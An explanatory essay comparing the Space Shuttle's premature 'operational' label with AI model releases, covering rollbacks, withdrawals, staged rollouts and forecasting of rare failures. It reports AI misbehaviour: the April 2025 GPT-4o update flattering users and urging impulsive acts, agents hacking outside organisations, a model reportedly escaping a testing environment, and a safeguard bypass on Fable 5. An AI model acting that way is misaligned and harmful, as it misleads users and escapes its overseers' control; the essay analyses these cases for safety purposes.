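# Where the Comparison Between Space Shuttle Operations and AI Product Releases Breaks Down

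## What did calling the Shuttle operational change, and why compare it with an AI release?

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011. In July 1982, after four test flights, President Ronald Reagan declared it operational, meaning that testing was over and it was ready for routine use. Fourteen astronauts later died in two accidents, aboard Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003. The official inquiries into both accidents faulted NASA for operating an experimental vehicle as though it were a routine one. Writers on artificial intelligence have since cited the Shuttle as a warning for their field, where companies release models to the public while still finding out what those models do.

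### Four flights and a declaration

Columbia, the first Space Shuttle orbiter to reach space, launched with two astronauts aboard on April 12, 1981, and landed two days later. It had lost 16 heat-shielding tiles, and another 148 were damaged. Three more flights followed over the next 15 months. On July 4, 1982, just after the fourth landed, President Reagan announced at Edwards Air Force Base in California that from the next flight the orbiters would be "fully operational, ready to provide economical and routine access to space".

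Four flights were weak evidence that the Shuttle was operational. NASA had tested the engines, boosters and fuel tank separately on the ground and had relied on analytical models to certify the assembled craft. Unlike earlier American spacecraft, the Shuttle carried a crew on its first orbital flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) put the failure rate of launch vehicles in general at between two and five percent. A vehicle that fails on five percent of its flights has about an 81 percent chance of completing four flights without a failure, so four safe landings did little to show whether the Shuttle was dependable.

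The Board gave two reasons why the Shuttle was declared operational so early, neither of which had to do with what engineers had learned in flight. First, NASA wanted quick presidential approval for a space station, which would not move forward while officials still considered the Shuttle developmental. Second, Ariane, a European rocket that had first flown in December 1979, was competing for commercial satellite launch contracts by 1982. NASA was offering launches at $42 million each, less than a third of what they cost, and in a 1983 brochure it called the Shuttle the most reliable launch system in the world.

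Even the White House was inconsistent about whether the Shuttle was operational. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* of June 1986 quotes a policy that Reagan announced on the same day, which set as the program's first priority "to make the system fully operational and cost-effective". The White House was therefore treating the next flight as operational while a fully operational Shuttle was still a goal. By September 1983 James Beggs, the head of NASA, was treating the matter as settled, saying "The Shuttle is now operational" in an interview arguing for the space station.

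### What changed at NASA

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into Challenger under former Secretary of State William Rogers, described in detail how the program ran after the declaration. Its findings, together with those of the Columbia board, reduce to four mechanisms that could operate in any organization that declares a system finished:

1. Less scrutiny: managers cut back on checking because they expect a routine system to need less of it.
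2. Narrower reporting: the rules oblige staff to tell senior managers about fewer kinds of problem.
3. A schedule built on the label: managers plan a pace of work that only a mature system could sustain.
4. Past success read as proof of safety: every use that ends without disaster counts as evidence that the known faults are harmless.

The first change was a drop in scrutiny. After the test flights ended, several of NASA's safety, reliability and quality offices lost people or functions, including the office at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the Shuttle's booster rockets. The Rogers Commission said the apparent reason was a belief that "routine" flights would need less of this work, and called that reasoning faulty. More flights meant more anomalies (unexpected events or departures from past experience), and each one might be relevant to the next launch. By 1986 the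 Chief Engineer, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

In March 1983 NASA reduced what the Shuttle's project offices had to report. These offices, such as the one for the boosters at Marshall, answered to the program office at Johnson Space Center in Houston, which answered to headquarters. Until then, they had to tell the program office about every problem, trend and fix that involved flight-critical hardware. The new rule covered only hardware that projects had in common and the physical connections between their parts. Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at Johnson, had submitted the change, and he explained in a May 1986 memo that the old requirements were "not productive for the operational phase". The Commission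 checked Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 and found that none had gone to program management, although one copy of each went to a flight control engineer in Houston.

An older rule may have lapsed in the same way. In 1981 the program manager sent the projects a letter instructing them to bring every official flight anomaly to a review board, but the attached sample form related to "Flight Test", the first four missions. Because the Shuttle had become operational by 1983, the Commission thought staff might well have read that year's change as replacing the 1981 instruction.

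Calling the Shuttle operational affected how NASA handled the O-rings, the part whose failure destroyed Challenger. These rubber seals kept burning gas inside the booster joints. After a flight in the spring of 1985, engineers found that gas had eaten 0.171 inches into one primary O-ring, more than twice the predicted maximum of 0.070 inches, and had also damaged the backup ring behind it. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, a formal notice of a problem serious enough to justify not flying. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. According to the Rogers Commission, neither the Shuttle program manager nor the head of space flight at headquarters knew of the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness to launch.

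Better reporting might not have saved the crew. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), which reviewed the same evidence, found that information about the faulty joint had reached all levels of Shuttle management, including through at least one detailed briefing at headquarters. It attributed the accident to several years of poor technical decisions by people who had the facts but did not grasp how serious they were.

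The Shuttle flew far less often than planned. An early plan called for one flight a week, and in 1985 NASA was still projecting 24 flights a year by 1990, though the Shuttle flew only nine times that year. Planners in the 1970s had allowed ten working days to prepare a returned orbiter for its next flight, but by the end of 1985 the average was 67 days. Spare parts were so short that technicians took 45 components from other orbiters to get Challenger ready. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that the drive for 24 flights "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and accepted that Congress had helped create the pressure.

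At that pace NASA could not finish learning from one flight before starting the next. It held the formal readiness review for Challenger's last mission, 51-L, while the preceding mission, 61-C, was still in orbit. On January 19, 1986, nine days before Challenger launched, inspectors found O-ring erosion in a joint of 61-C's left booster and more O-ring damage at both nozzles. The erosion was still not in NASA's problem-tracking system when Challenger lifted off. 61-C had also landed with badly damaged brakes. The manager in charge of brakes first heard about the damage the day before Challenger launched and did not learn how bad it was until two days after the accident.

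The O-rings also show how a run of successes can mislead. On the first nine Shuttle flights, engineers found one anomaly in the O-rings of the field joints, which connect the booster segments. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had erosion or leaking gas there. Nobody did a trend analysis. Wiley Bunn, the quality director at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had the figures all along and that, set out properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you". A likely cause was that technicians, as a safety measure, had doubled the air pressure in a leak test, which blew holes in the putty that shielded the seals from hot gas. In mid-1985, project staff told the head of space flight that the higher pressure would reduce erosion. By then, all four nozzle joints that had gone through the high-pressure test had eroded.

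All 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger's final launch returned safely, which made the danger easier to overlook. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how engineers treated each anomaly that did not end in catastrophe as evidence for flying again, and so came to accept a wider range of damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The safe returns were also weak evidence that the Shuttle was safe, since a vehicle that fails on two percent of its flights has about a 62 percent chance of completing 24 in a row.

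### How much of this to blame on the label

All of these changes were in place by January 1986, but not all of them began with the declaration. NASA's safety program had been weakening since the end of the Apollo moon landings, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed cuts in safety staff before Challenger to budget shortages. The Crew Safety Panel, a group of engineers, managers and astronauts, met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 to look for hazards to Shuttle crews. It had effectively stopped work by 1980, before the first orbital test flight, so operational status cannot explain its end. Its charter did cover only the "design, development and flight test phases", which looks like an early case of planning to check less once testing ended.

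NASA also began accepting O-ring damage before it called the Shuttle operational. Vaughan, in *Changing NASA* (2006), dates the first erosion to the second flight, when the program was still in its test phase. NASA treated falling foam, which later led to the loss of Columbia, as a maintenance matter even earlier, because it had budgeted for tile repairs before the Shuttle flew. Engineers expected anomalies on every mission of an experimental vehicle, so no single one looked alarming. Calling a system experimental therefore does not keep people alert, and it can give them a reason to dismiss problems. Vaughan also finds that successful flights strengthened the belief that the Shuttle was operational.

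Some insiders denied that the word had misled them. Richard Truly, who ran space flight at headquarters when the Shuttle returned to service in 1988, said, "I don't think calling it operational fooled anybody within the program." He thought NASA had used the word as a signal to the public, and should not have. His view has some support, since NASA's outside safety advisers had said in 1985 that the Shuttle was not operational and that the agency should stop treating it as if it were. But the Raines memo is hard to reconcile with his view, because a senior safety official removed a reporting rule, giving the operational phase as the reason, and the program office approved the change.

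NASA largely stopped calling the Shuttle operational after 1986, so the years that followed are a rough test of how much the label mattered. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the agency no longer described the Shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is, but still planned as if it could launch on or near any date managers chose. Schedule pressure returned, the safety staff shrank again, and in 2003 Columbia broke up on its way home. The organizational causes in the Board's formal statement included "mischaracterizations of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental", along with the compromises that won approval for the Shuttle, years of tight budgets, schedule pressure and the lack of an agreed national vision for spaceflight.

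Calling the Shuttle operational contributed most to the narrower reporting. The responsible official cited the label as a reason, though only in a memo written three years later. The label probably also contributed substantially to the loss of scrutiny, although money mattered too. The schedule dates from 1970, when NASA justified the Shuttle on paper with 50 flights a year, but the declaration made that promise harder to withdraw. The label contributed least to the habit of treating success as proof of safety. On this evidence, the decline had begun before the declaration, which gave managers a respectable reason to remove checks that shortages of money and time were already weakening.

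### What goes into an AI release

An AI release makes a model, or a new version of one, available to people outside the company or laboratory that developed it. The released product is made up of parts, some much easier to change than others.

The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Developers then train the model further, often called fine-tuning, to adjust the weights so that it follows instructions, for example, or declines dangerous requests. Changing behavior this way requires more training and a new round of tests. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, is much easier to change because a developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. Filters are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model produces.

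The developer also decides who gets the new version and when. In a staged rollout, a small share of users receive it first, and the developer widens access if nothing goes wrong. Most people use models that run on the developer's computers, but some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) define an AI system even more broadly. They include the user interface, logs and test suites, as well as the company's review procedures and staff incentives, because they argue that safety depends on how all of these work together. The Shuttle supports this view, since a reporting rule and a safety office were as much a part of how it flew as the O-rings were.

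Developers usually label a model's release as, for example, experimental, preview or generally available. "Generally available" is the closest AI equivalent of operational status, because developers use it to tell customers that they can build on the product. Each developer largely decides what the labels mean and what requirements a model must meet for each one.

### Who makes the comparison

Several writers have used the Challenger accident to discuss AI. Pike, in *What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (2025), notes that NASA reformed only after a catastrophe and asks what AI's equivalent will be. Tkeshelashvili and Saade, in *Navigating AI Compliance* (2024), look for patterns in past failures and show the exploding Shuttle on their cover, next to Chernobyl and the blood-testing company Theranos. The programmer Simon Willison, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends an essay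 by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to companies selling AI.

The Shuttle was competing with Ariane for launch contracts, and the Columbia board gave this as one of two reasons for the early declaration that the Shuttle was operational. In this respect the Shuttle resembles AI, where developers release models in open competition with one another. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) uses Challenger to argue that a careless organization can kill people even when it has no urgent need to beat a rival. The paper is right that the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by 1986, but that race was not the only competition the Shuttle had faced.

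Most of these writers take a general lesson from Challenger about organizations that ignore warnings. The comparison between Reagan's declaration and an AI release is narrower and rests on one resemblance. In both cases, an institution with commercial reasons to hurry announces that people can rely on a system while its makers are still learning how it behaves.

But four differences might each limit how far the lesson applies. A developer can patch a model after release or roll it back to an earlier version, whereas NASA could ground and repair its fleet but could not bring back a lost orbiter and its crew. A Shuttle flight put about seven people at risk, while a popular model serves millions at once. The Shuttle's two fatal failures were sudden and obvious, but many of the harms from AI are small and become serious only as they add up. The danger in a Shuttle was also physical, while much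 of what can go wrong with an AI model, such as bad advice or an unfair loan decision, involves no physical accident.

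## Can a bad AI release be undone when a lost Shuttle cannot?

A developer can often restore an earlier version of a model within about a day. NASA had no such option for a damaged orbiter in flight. But restoring the earlier version does not undo any harm the faulty one already caused, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot get them back.

### What NASA could and could not undo

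Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and its crew had no means of escape. A piece of foam came off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003, and struck the left wing, but the orbiter flew for 16 days before it broke up on the way home. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later asked NASA whether the crew could have survived if managers had learned of the damage early.

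One option was to repair the wing in orbit. Astronauts would have gone outside and filled the hole, which NASA assumed was six inches across, with metal tools and scraps of titanium from the cabin. A bag of water, left to freeze, would have held the metal in place. NASA rated this plan "high risk" because it could not show that the repair would last through re-entry. Even if the repair had lasted, the crew would have bailed out before landing.

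The better option was to send Atlantis, which technicians were already preparing for a launch on March 1. By working around the clock, they could have had it ready by February 10 without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's crew could have survived until about February 15, when the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air would have run out. That would have left about five days for Atlantis to reach the crew and bring them aboard by spacewalk. The Board's report describes the rescue as "challenging but feasible", though it would have needed flawless preparation and exposed a second crew to the same danger from foam.

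Both plans assumed that managers would know within the first week that the damage might be catastrophic, but they never found out. Staff made three requests for pictures of the orbiter in space, and managers obtained none. Columbia's crew may have lost a chance of rescue because nobody looked at the wing. Similarly, an AI developer can only reverse a fault that it has noticed.

NASA could also stop flying. It grounded the fleet for 32 months after Challenger, until September 1988, and for almost 30 months after Columbia, until July 2005. On the first flight back in 2005, another large piece of foam came off the fuel tank, and NASA did not launch again for nearly a year.

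NASA used these pauses to change the vehicle. After Challenger it redesigned the booster joints and added a third O-ring. After Columbia it removed from the design the section of foam that had hit the wing, and it gave crews a sensor boom for inspecting the heat shield in orbit. Engineers also made smaller modifications between ordinary flights, and NASA replaced Challenger with a new orbiter, Endeavour, which first flew in 1992. So NASA could patch the Shuttle too, and much of the difference from an AI model is in the speed and cost of the fixes. But NASA could not bring back the crews, and an AI developer likewise cannot undo harm its model has already done.

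### Ways to correct a released model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers has five main ways to correct it:

1. System prompt: a rewrite can take only hours, but the model's underlying tendencies stay the same and may still show in some conversations.
2. Filters: adjusting them or training new ones can take days or weeks.
3. Rollback: the developer replaces the current version with an earlier one. Users lose the improvements along with the fault, and any faults in the earlier version return.
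4. Retraining: further training can remove the cause of a fault, but it takes longer than a rollback and may introduce other faults.
5. Withdrawal: the developer removes the model from service.

Withdrawal comes last because developers are reluctant to use it. They can switch a model off quickly, but customers then lose everything useful about it along with the fault.

A notice reproduced in Willison (2026) shows that a system prompt can fill a gap in a model's knowledge without retraining. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspended two of them in June 2026. Their training data ended before then, so the models had no information about the episode. Anthropic added a few sentences to the system prompt that gave the dates and told Claude to confirm the events if a user asked.

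### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is well documented. The update, released in late April 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

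The table uses OpenAI's dates. The last column gives the assumed share of ChatGPT use that involved the new version each day, which allows a rough estimate of exposure.

| Day | What OpenAI did | Assumed share of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout | 25% |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the rollout | 75% |
| Saturday, April 26 | Monitored early use and feedback | 100% |
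| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving; changed the system prompt late that night | 100% |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours | 75% |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Finished the rollback | 25% |

These shares add up to four full days of use. At the end of March 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Average daily use was therefore between about 71 million people, if each user opened it only one day a week, and 500 million, if all of them opened it daily. Over four days, that comes to between about 290 million and 2 billion user-days (one person using ChatGPT on one day). Both figures are somewhat too high because some of that use went to other models, and most of the conversations probably did no harm. Still, three quarters of the exposure came before the first correction, even though OpenAI responded within three days of completing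 the rollout.

The fault came from combining changes that had each looked like improvements. OpenAI trains a model of this kind by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting the weights so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

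Suppose, for example, that the main signal carries 60 percent of the total weight, and the developer adds a new signal half as heavy as all the existing ones combined. The main signal's share falls to 40 percent, although nobody has changed the signal itself. If the new signal rewards agreeable answers, as OpenAI says user feedback sometimes does, the model will become more agreeable.

OpenAI tested the combined version before releasing it. The automated test results looked good, but none of the automated tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who talked with the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, and OpenAI released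 it, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* under the same title, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the expert testers. The A/B test was especially unsuited to catching sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like a model that flatters them.

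NASA's decision about the foam strike went wrong in much the same way as OpenAI's release decision. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had required engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, when the engineers should have had to prove that it was safe. OpenAI's testers likewise had only an impression to set against favorable numbers. Unlike NASA, OpenAI could reverse its decision on Monday.

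### What remains after a rollback

OpenAI caught the GPT-4o fault quickly because it was easy to see. A fault that appears in one conversation in a thousand, or only in a language that few of the developer's staff speak, could go unnoticed for months, so a fast rollback would do little to reduce users' exposure to it.

Some users will also have acted on what the model told them. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year earlier. Restoring the old version on Tuesday did not help anyone who had quit a job or cut off a relative that weekend with the model's encouragement.

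A developer also cannot retrieve what a model has already produced or disclosed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X in January 2026 over its AI tool, Grok. Manipulated sexual images, possibly including some of children, had appeared on the site. A new filter can stop a tool from making more such images, but the people in the existing ones still have to live with the copies. A filter also cannot take back private data or attack instructions that a model has already given out.

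AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, add another problem because they can send messages, delete files or break into computers without waiting for a person to read an answer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Restoring an earlier model would not repair those organizations' systems. Whether anyone can reverse an agent's actions depends on the affected system, for example on whether its owner kept backups.

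Open-weight models are the clearest exception to the idea that software can be recalled, so they have to be checked before release, as a Shuttle has to be checked before launch. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone running a copy can remove the system prompt and filters. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released the open-weight model WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then, other people had downloaded the weights and were posting them elsewhere.

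That permanence has some value to users, since no company can take away an open-weight model they rely on. OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o showed how much this can matter. When the company launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, by which time, according to the company, only 0.1 percent of users were choosing it each day. That was still a great many people, and some of them campaigned to keep it.

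So withdrawing a model can be hard even when the developer has the technical means to do it. The protesters had a reasonable complaint, because OpenAI had given them no warning in August. But a model that flatters people is likely to win their loyalty, so the most sycophantic models may be the hardest to withdraw.

### Withdrawals in 2026, and who can order one

In June 2026 a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on June 9. The two shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The order arrived on June 12 and required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those on its own staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*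 (2026) reported that it came from the Commerce Department. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make it identify weaknesses in software. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not be cause for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company then trained a new filter to block the technique. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed the restrictions on June 30 after a review, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

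The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model from a very large number of people almost at once. It is less clear how much safer this made anyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names eight other models, some much weaker, that could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, an attacker could have used one of those models instead. Grounding the Shuttle, by contrast, removed the danger completely because there was only one fleet.

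Companies also withdraw AI products under public pressure. In July 2026, Meta removed an Instagram AI feature after users complained about privacy (Lacsina, *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*).

The Commerce Department acted through export controls, which exist to keep technology out of foreign hands. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this an escalation in how the United States uses them. Export controls are a poor fit for a safety recall, because the order depended on who was using the model and the fault had nothing to do with nationality. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

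The European Union's AI Act comes closer to this. It lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission's *Article 93* page calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores it. The *Article 101* page puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

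These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it would talk to providers first and use formal powers if talking was not enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates the first formal requests to August 24. By September 11 the Commission's tone was sharper. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

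The Commission may still struggle to use the power. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report, which found that planned staffing at the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The hacking incidents also raised uncertainty, reported by Euronews, over whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. A recall takes a product off the market, so it is an awkward remedy for a model the developer uses only internally. It would also do little about an open-weight model, since the Commission could stop the developer from distributing the weights but could not collect the copies already downloaded.

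### Patches and untested combinations

Every correction also changes the product that the developer tested. A chatbot combines a model with a system prompt, filters, a memory of past conversations and tools such as web search. If each of these five parts has three versions, there are 243 possible combinations, and a developer will have tested only a few. Replacing one part, even with a better one, can produce a combination that nobody has tested.

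The GPT-4o update was a partial example. OpenAI evaluated both the individual changes and the finished model, but it did not test the finished model for the fault that combining the changes had produced. Emergency patches are checked even less, because a developer rewriting a system prompt late on a Sunday night has little time to repeat its usual tests.

Anthropic said its new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests instead, so a programmer could get help from two different models on the same job.

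NASA's higher-pressure leak test, which damaged the putty around the O-rings, had the same kind of side effect.

Makers of aircraft software have a stricter routine. Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept, a developer keeps a record of each version and links every requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. These links help engineers work out which parts a change could affect, and they retest those parts before the new version enters service. The method failed on the 737 MAX, where Boeing made a flight-control program more powerful after its initial safety assessment, and two crashes killed 346 people.

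AI developers cannot fully copy this, because retraining changes weights that the model uses for many different tasks. Nobody can yet inspect a change meant to improve the model's tone and show that its medical advice will stay the same. Unlike aircraft makers, developers can run thousands of automated tests on a new version quickly and cheaply. Running them after every patch would catch many unwanted changes, but only the kinds that someone had thought to measure.

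### Learning through release

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, its term for releasing models early and improving them in stages. The case for it is that testing has limits, because a company's staff cannot imagine everything the public will do with a model. The GPT-4o update supports this, since so many people were using the model in a way OpenAI had not been focusing on. Holding a model back until it seems perfect would not reveal such uses. Meanwhile, the developer would keep building stronger models, so the public would first encounter AI when its mistakes were more dangerous and nobody outside the company had practice in handling them. Frequent small releases let people find faults while they are still easy to fix.

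NASA could not start small in a comparable way, because the Shuttle's first orbital flight carried two astronauts. A company that treats each release as a test, says so, and investigates every anomaly is doing what the Shuttle inquiries faulted NASA for not doing. This argument is strong for faults that show up quickly and do limited damage, but it does not work for a failure so serious that there would be no second attempt.

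The main objection is that a company that can fix a product cheaply has less reason to test it first. Suppose a test costs $1 million, including the delay, and lowers the chance of a bad release by 10 percentage points. If a bad release would cost the company $50 million to fix, the test saves it $5 million on average and is worth running. If a rollback cuts that cost to $2 million, the test saves only $200,000, and the company saves money by skipping it. Suppose also that users suffer $20 million in harm before the rollback. The test would spare them $2 million on average, twice what it costs, but the company has a financial reason to run it only if lawsuits, regulators or departing customers make it pay for that harm.

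These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence that companies reason this way. Some evidence comes from the Shuttle program, where having a budget for tile repairs had led NASA to treat falling foam as routine maintenance. OpenAI said it released the GPT-4o update because its users had reacted positively, and did not mention how easily it could reverse the decision. Afterwards it promised to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and to let volunteers try some versions early.

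In 2026, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company still had a motive to check models before release, even though it could easily repair them afterwards. But the GPT-4o episode had been public and embarrassing, and a developer whose mistakes attract less notice would have less reason to be as careful.

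## What does serving millions of people at once reveal about safety?

The case for learning through release depends on how quickly use reveals a model's faults. People soon notice common, obvious faults, but others can remain undetected no matter how many people use the model.

The Shuttle flew 135 missions, according to NASA's *The Space Shuttle*. At its loss rate of 2 in 135, a run of 24 safe flights would occur about 70 percent of the time. Even with the full record, two losses are so few that the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

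By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A year later, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit* reported that OpenAI's models had more than 1 billion active users. Most of these exchanges carry far less risk than a spaceflight, but there are enough of them to measure failure rates that NASA could only estimate.

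Shuttle flights also came one after another, so NASA had at least some chance to study each before the next. An AI model holds many conversations at once, so a fault in a new model can reach thousands of people before anyone has looked into the first case.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose a fault has probability p of appearing in any one trial, such as a flight or a conversation. The chance that a trial passes without it is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that n of them all pass without it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

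1 − (1 − p)^n

Take a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, in a model that handles 100 million conversations a day.

| Stage | Conversations | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests before release | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Release to 1% of users, one day | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| Release to 1% of users, one week | 7 million | 7 | 99.9% |
| Full release, one day | 100 million | 100 | Practically 100% |

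The developer would probably finish testing without seeing the fault, and then about 100 people a day would run into it. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it before release, the developer would need about 3 million test conversations and a reliable way to check every one.

Even an AI model that met aviation's reliability standards would sometimes fail at this scale. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a limit of one failure per billion hours of operation for a critical function such as flight control. A model that failed once in a billion conversations would still fail about every ten days at 100 million conversations a day. A conversation is very different from an hour of flight, and most bad answers do not endanger a planeload of people. But a failure rate that seems negligible for one user can still produce regular failures across millions of users.

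### What a staged rollout can catch

A staged rollout limits the damage while the developer watches for trouble. If a product handles 100 million conversations a day and a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a release to 1 percent of users exposes about 100 people a day to the fault, compared with about 10,000 for a full release. The developer can then stop the rollout before most users have seen the new version.

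The one-in-a-million fault would occur about once a day during this stage. If only one affected user in 100 noticed and reported it, the developer would wait about 100 days for a report, and would almost certainly have released the model to everyone by then. The report would also arrive among many unrelated complaints.

OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update exposed users to a common fault, flattery, but the company missed the problem because users liked being flattered. A small rollout can also fail to reveal a fault if the first users are volunteers or all live in one country, because they may never ask the kind of question that triggers it.

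### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A developer can also try to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in its tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses near misses.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query might get 9,999 refusals and one dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues call the share of answers that show the unwanted behavior the query's elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 would almost always pass an ordinary test, as would a query with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. Measuring the difference shows how close the model came to failing. The method has four steps:

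1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). On this scale, the highest scores tend to lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
3. Fit a line to the ten highest scores.
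4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same proportion. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−6, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then 10^−4.5 (about 1 in 32,000) for 10,000 queries and 10^−3.375 (about 1 in 2,400) for 100,000.

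The researchers can also forecast the chance that the release produces at least one bad answer, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query. They found that this chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a bad answer.

The researchers tested the method on Claude models, using queries another model had written to elicit information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72 percent were. An error of that size could confuse a query that works once in 100 tries with one that works once in 1,000, but ordinary testing would have given no estimate at all.

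The method assumes that test queries resemble the ones people will send after release. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for new models. Small differences can matter too. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to a prompt's form switched models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. The experiments also extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many queries, while going from 10,000 tests to a day of 100 million conversations would mean extrapolating 10,000-fold.

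In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found a more basic weakness, which is that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

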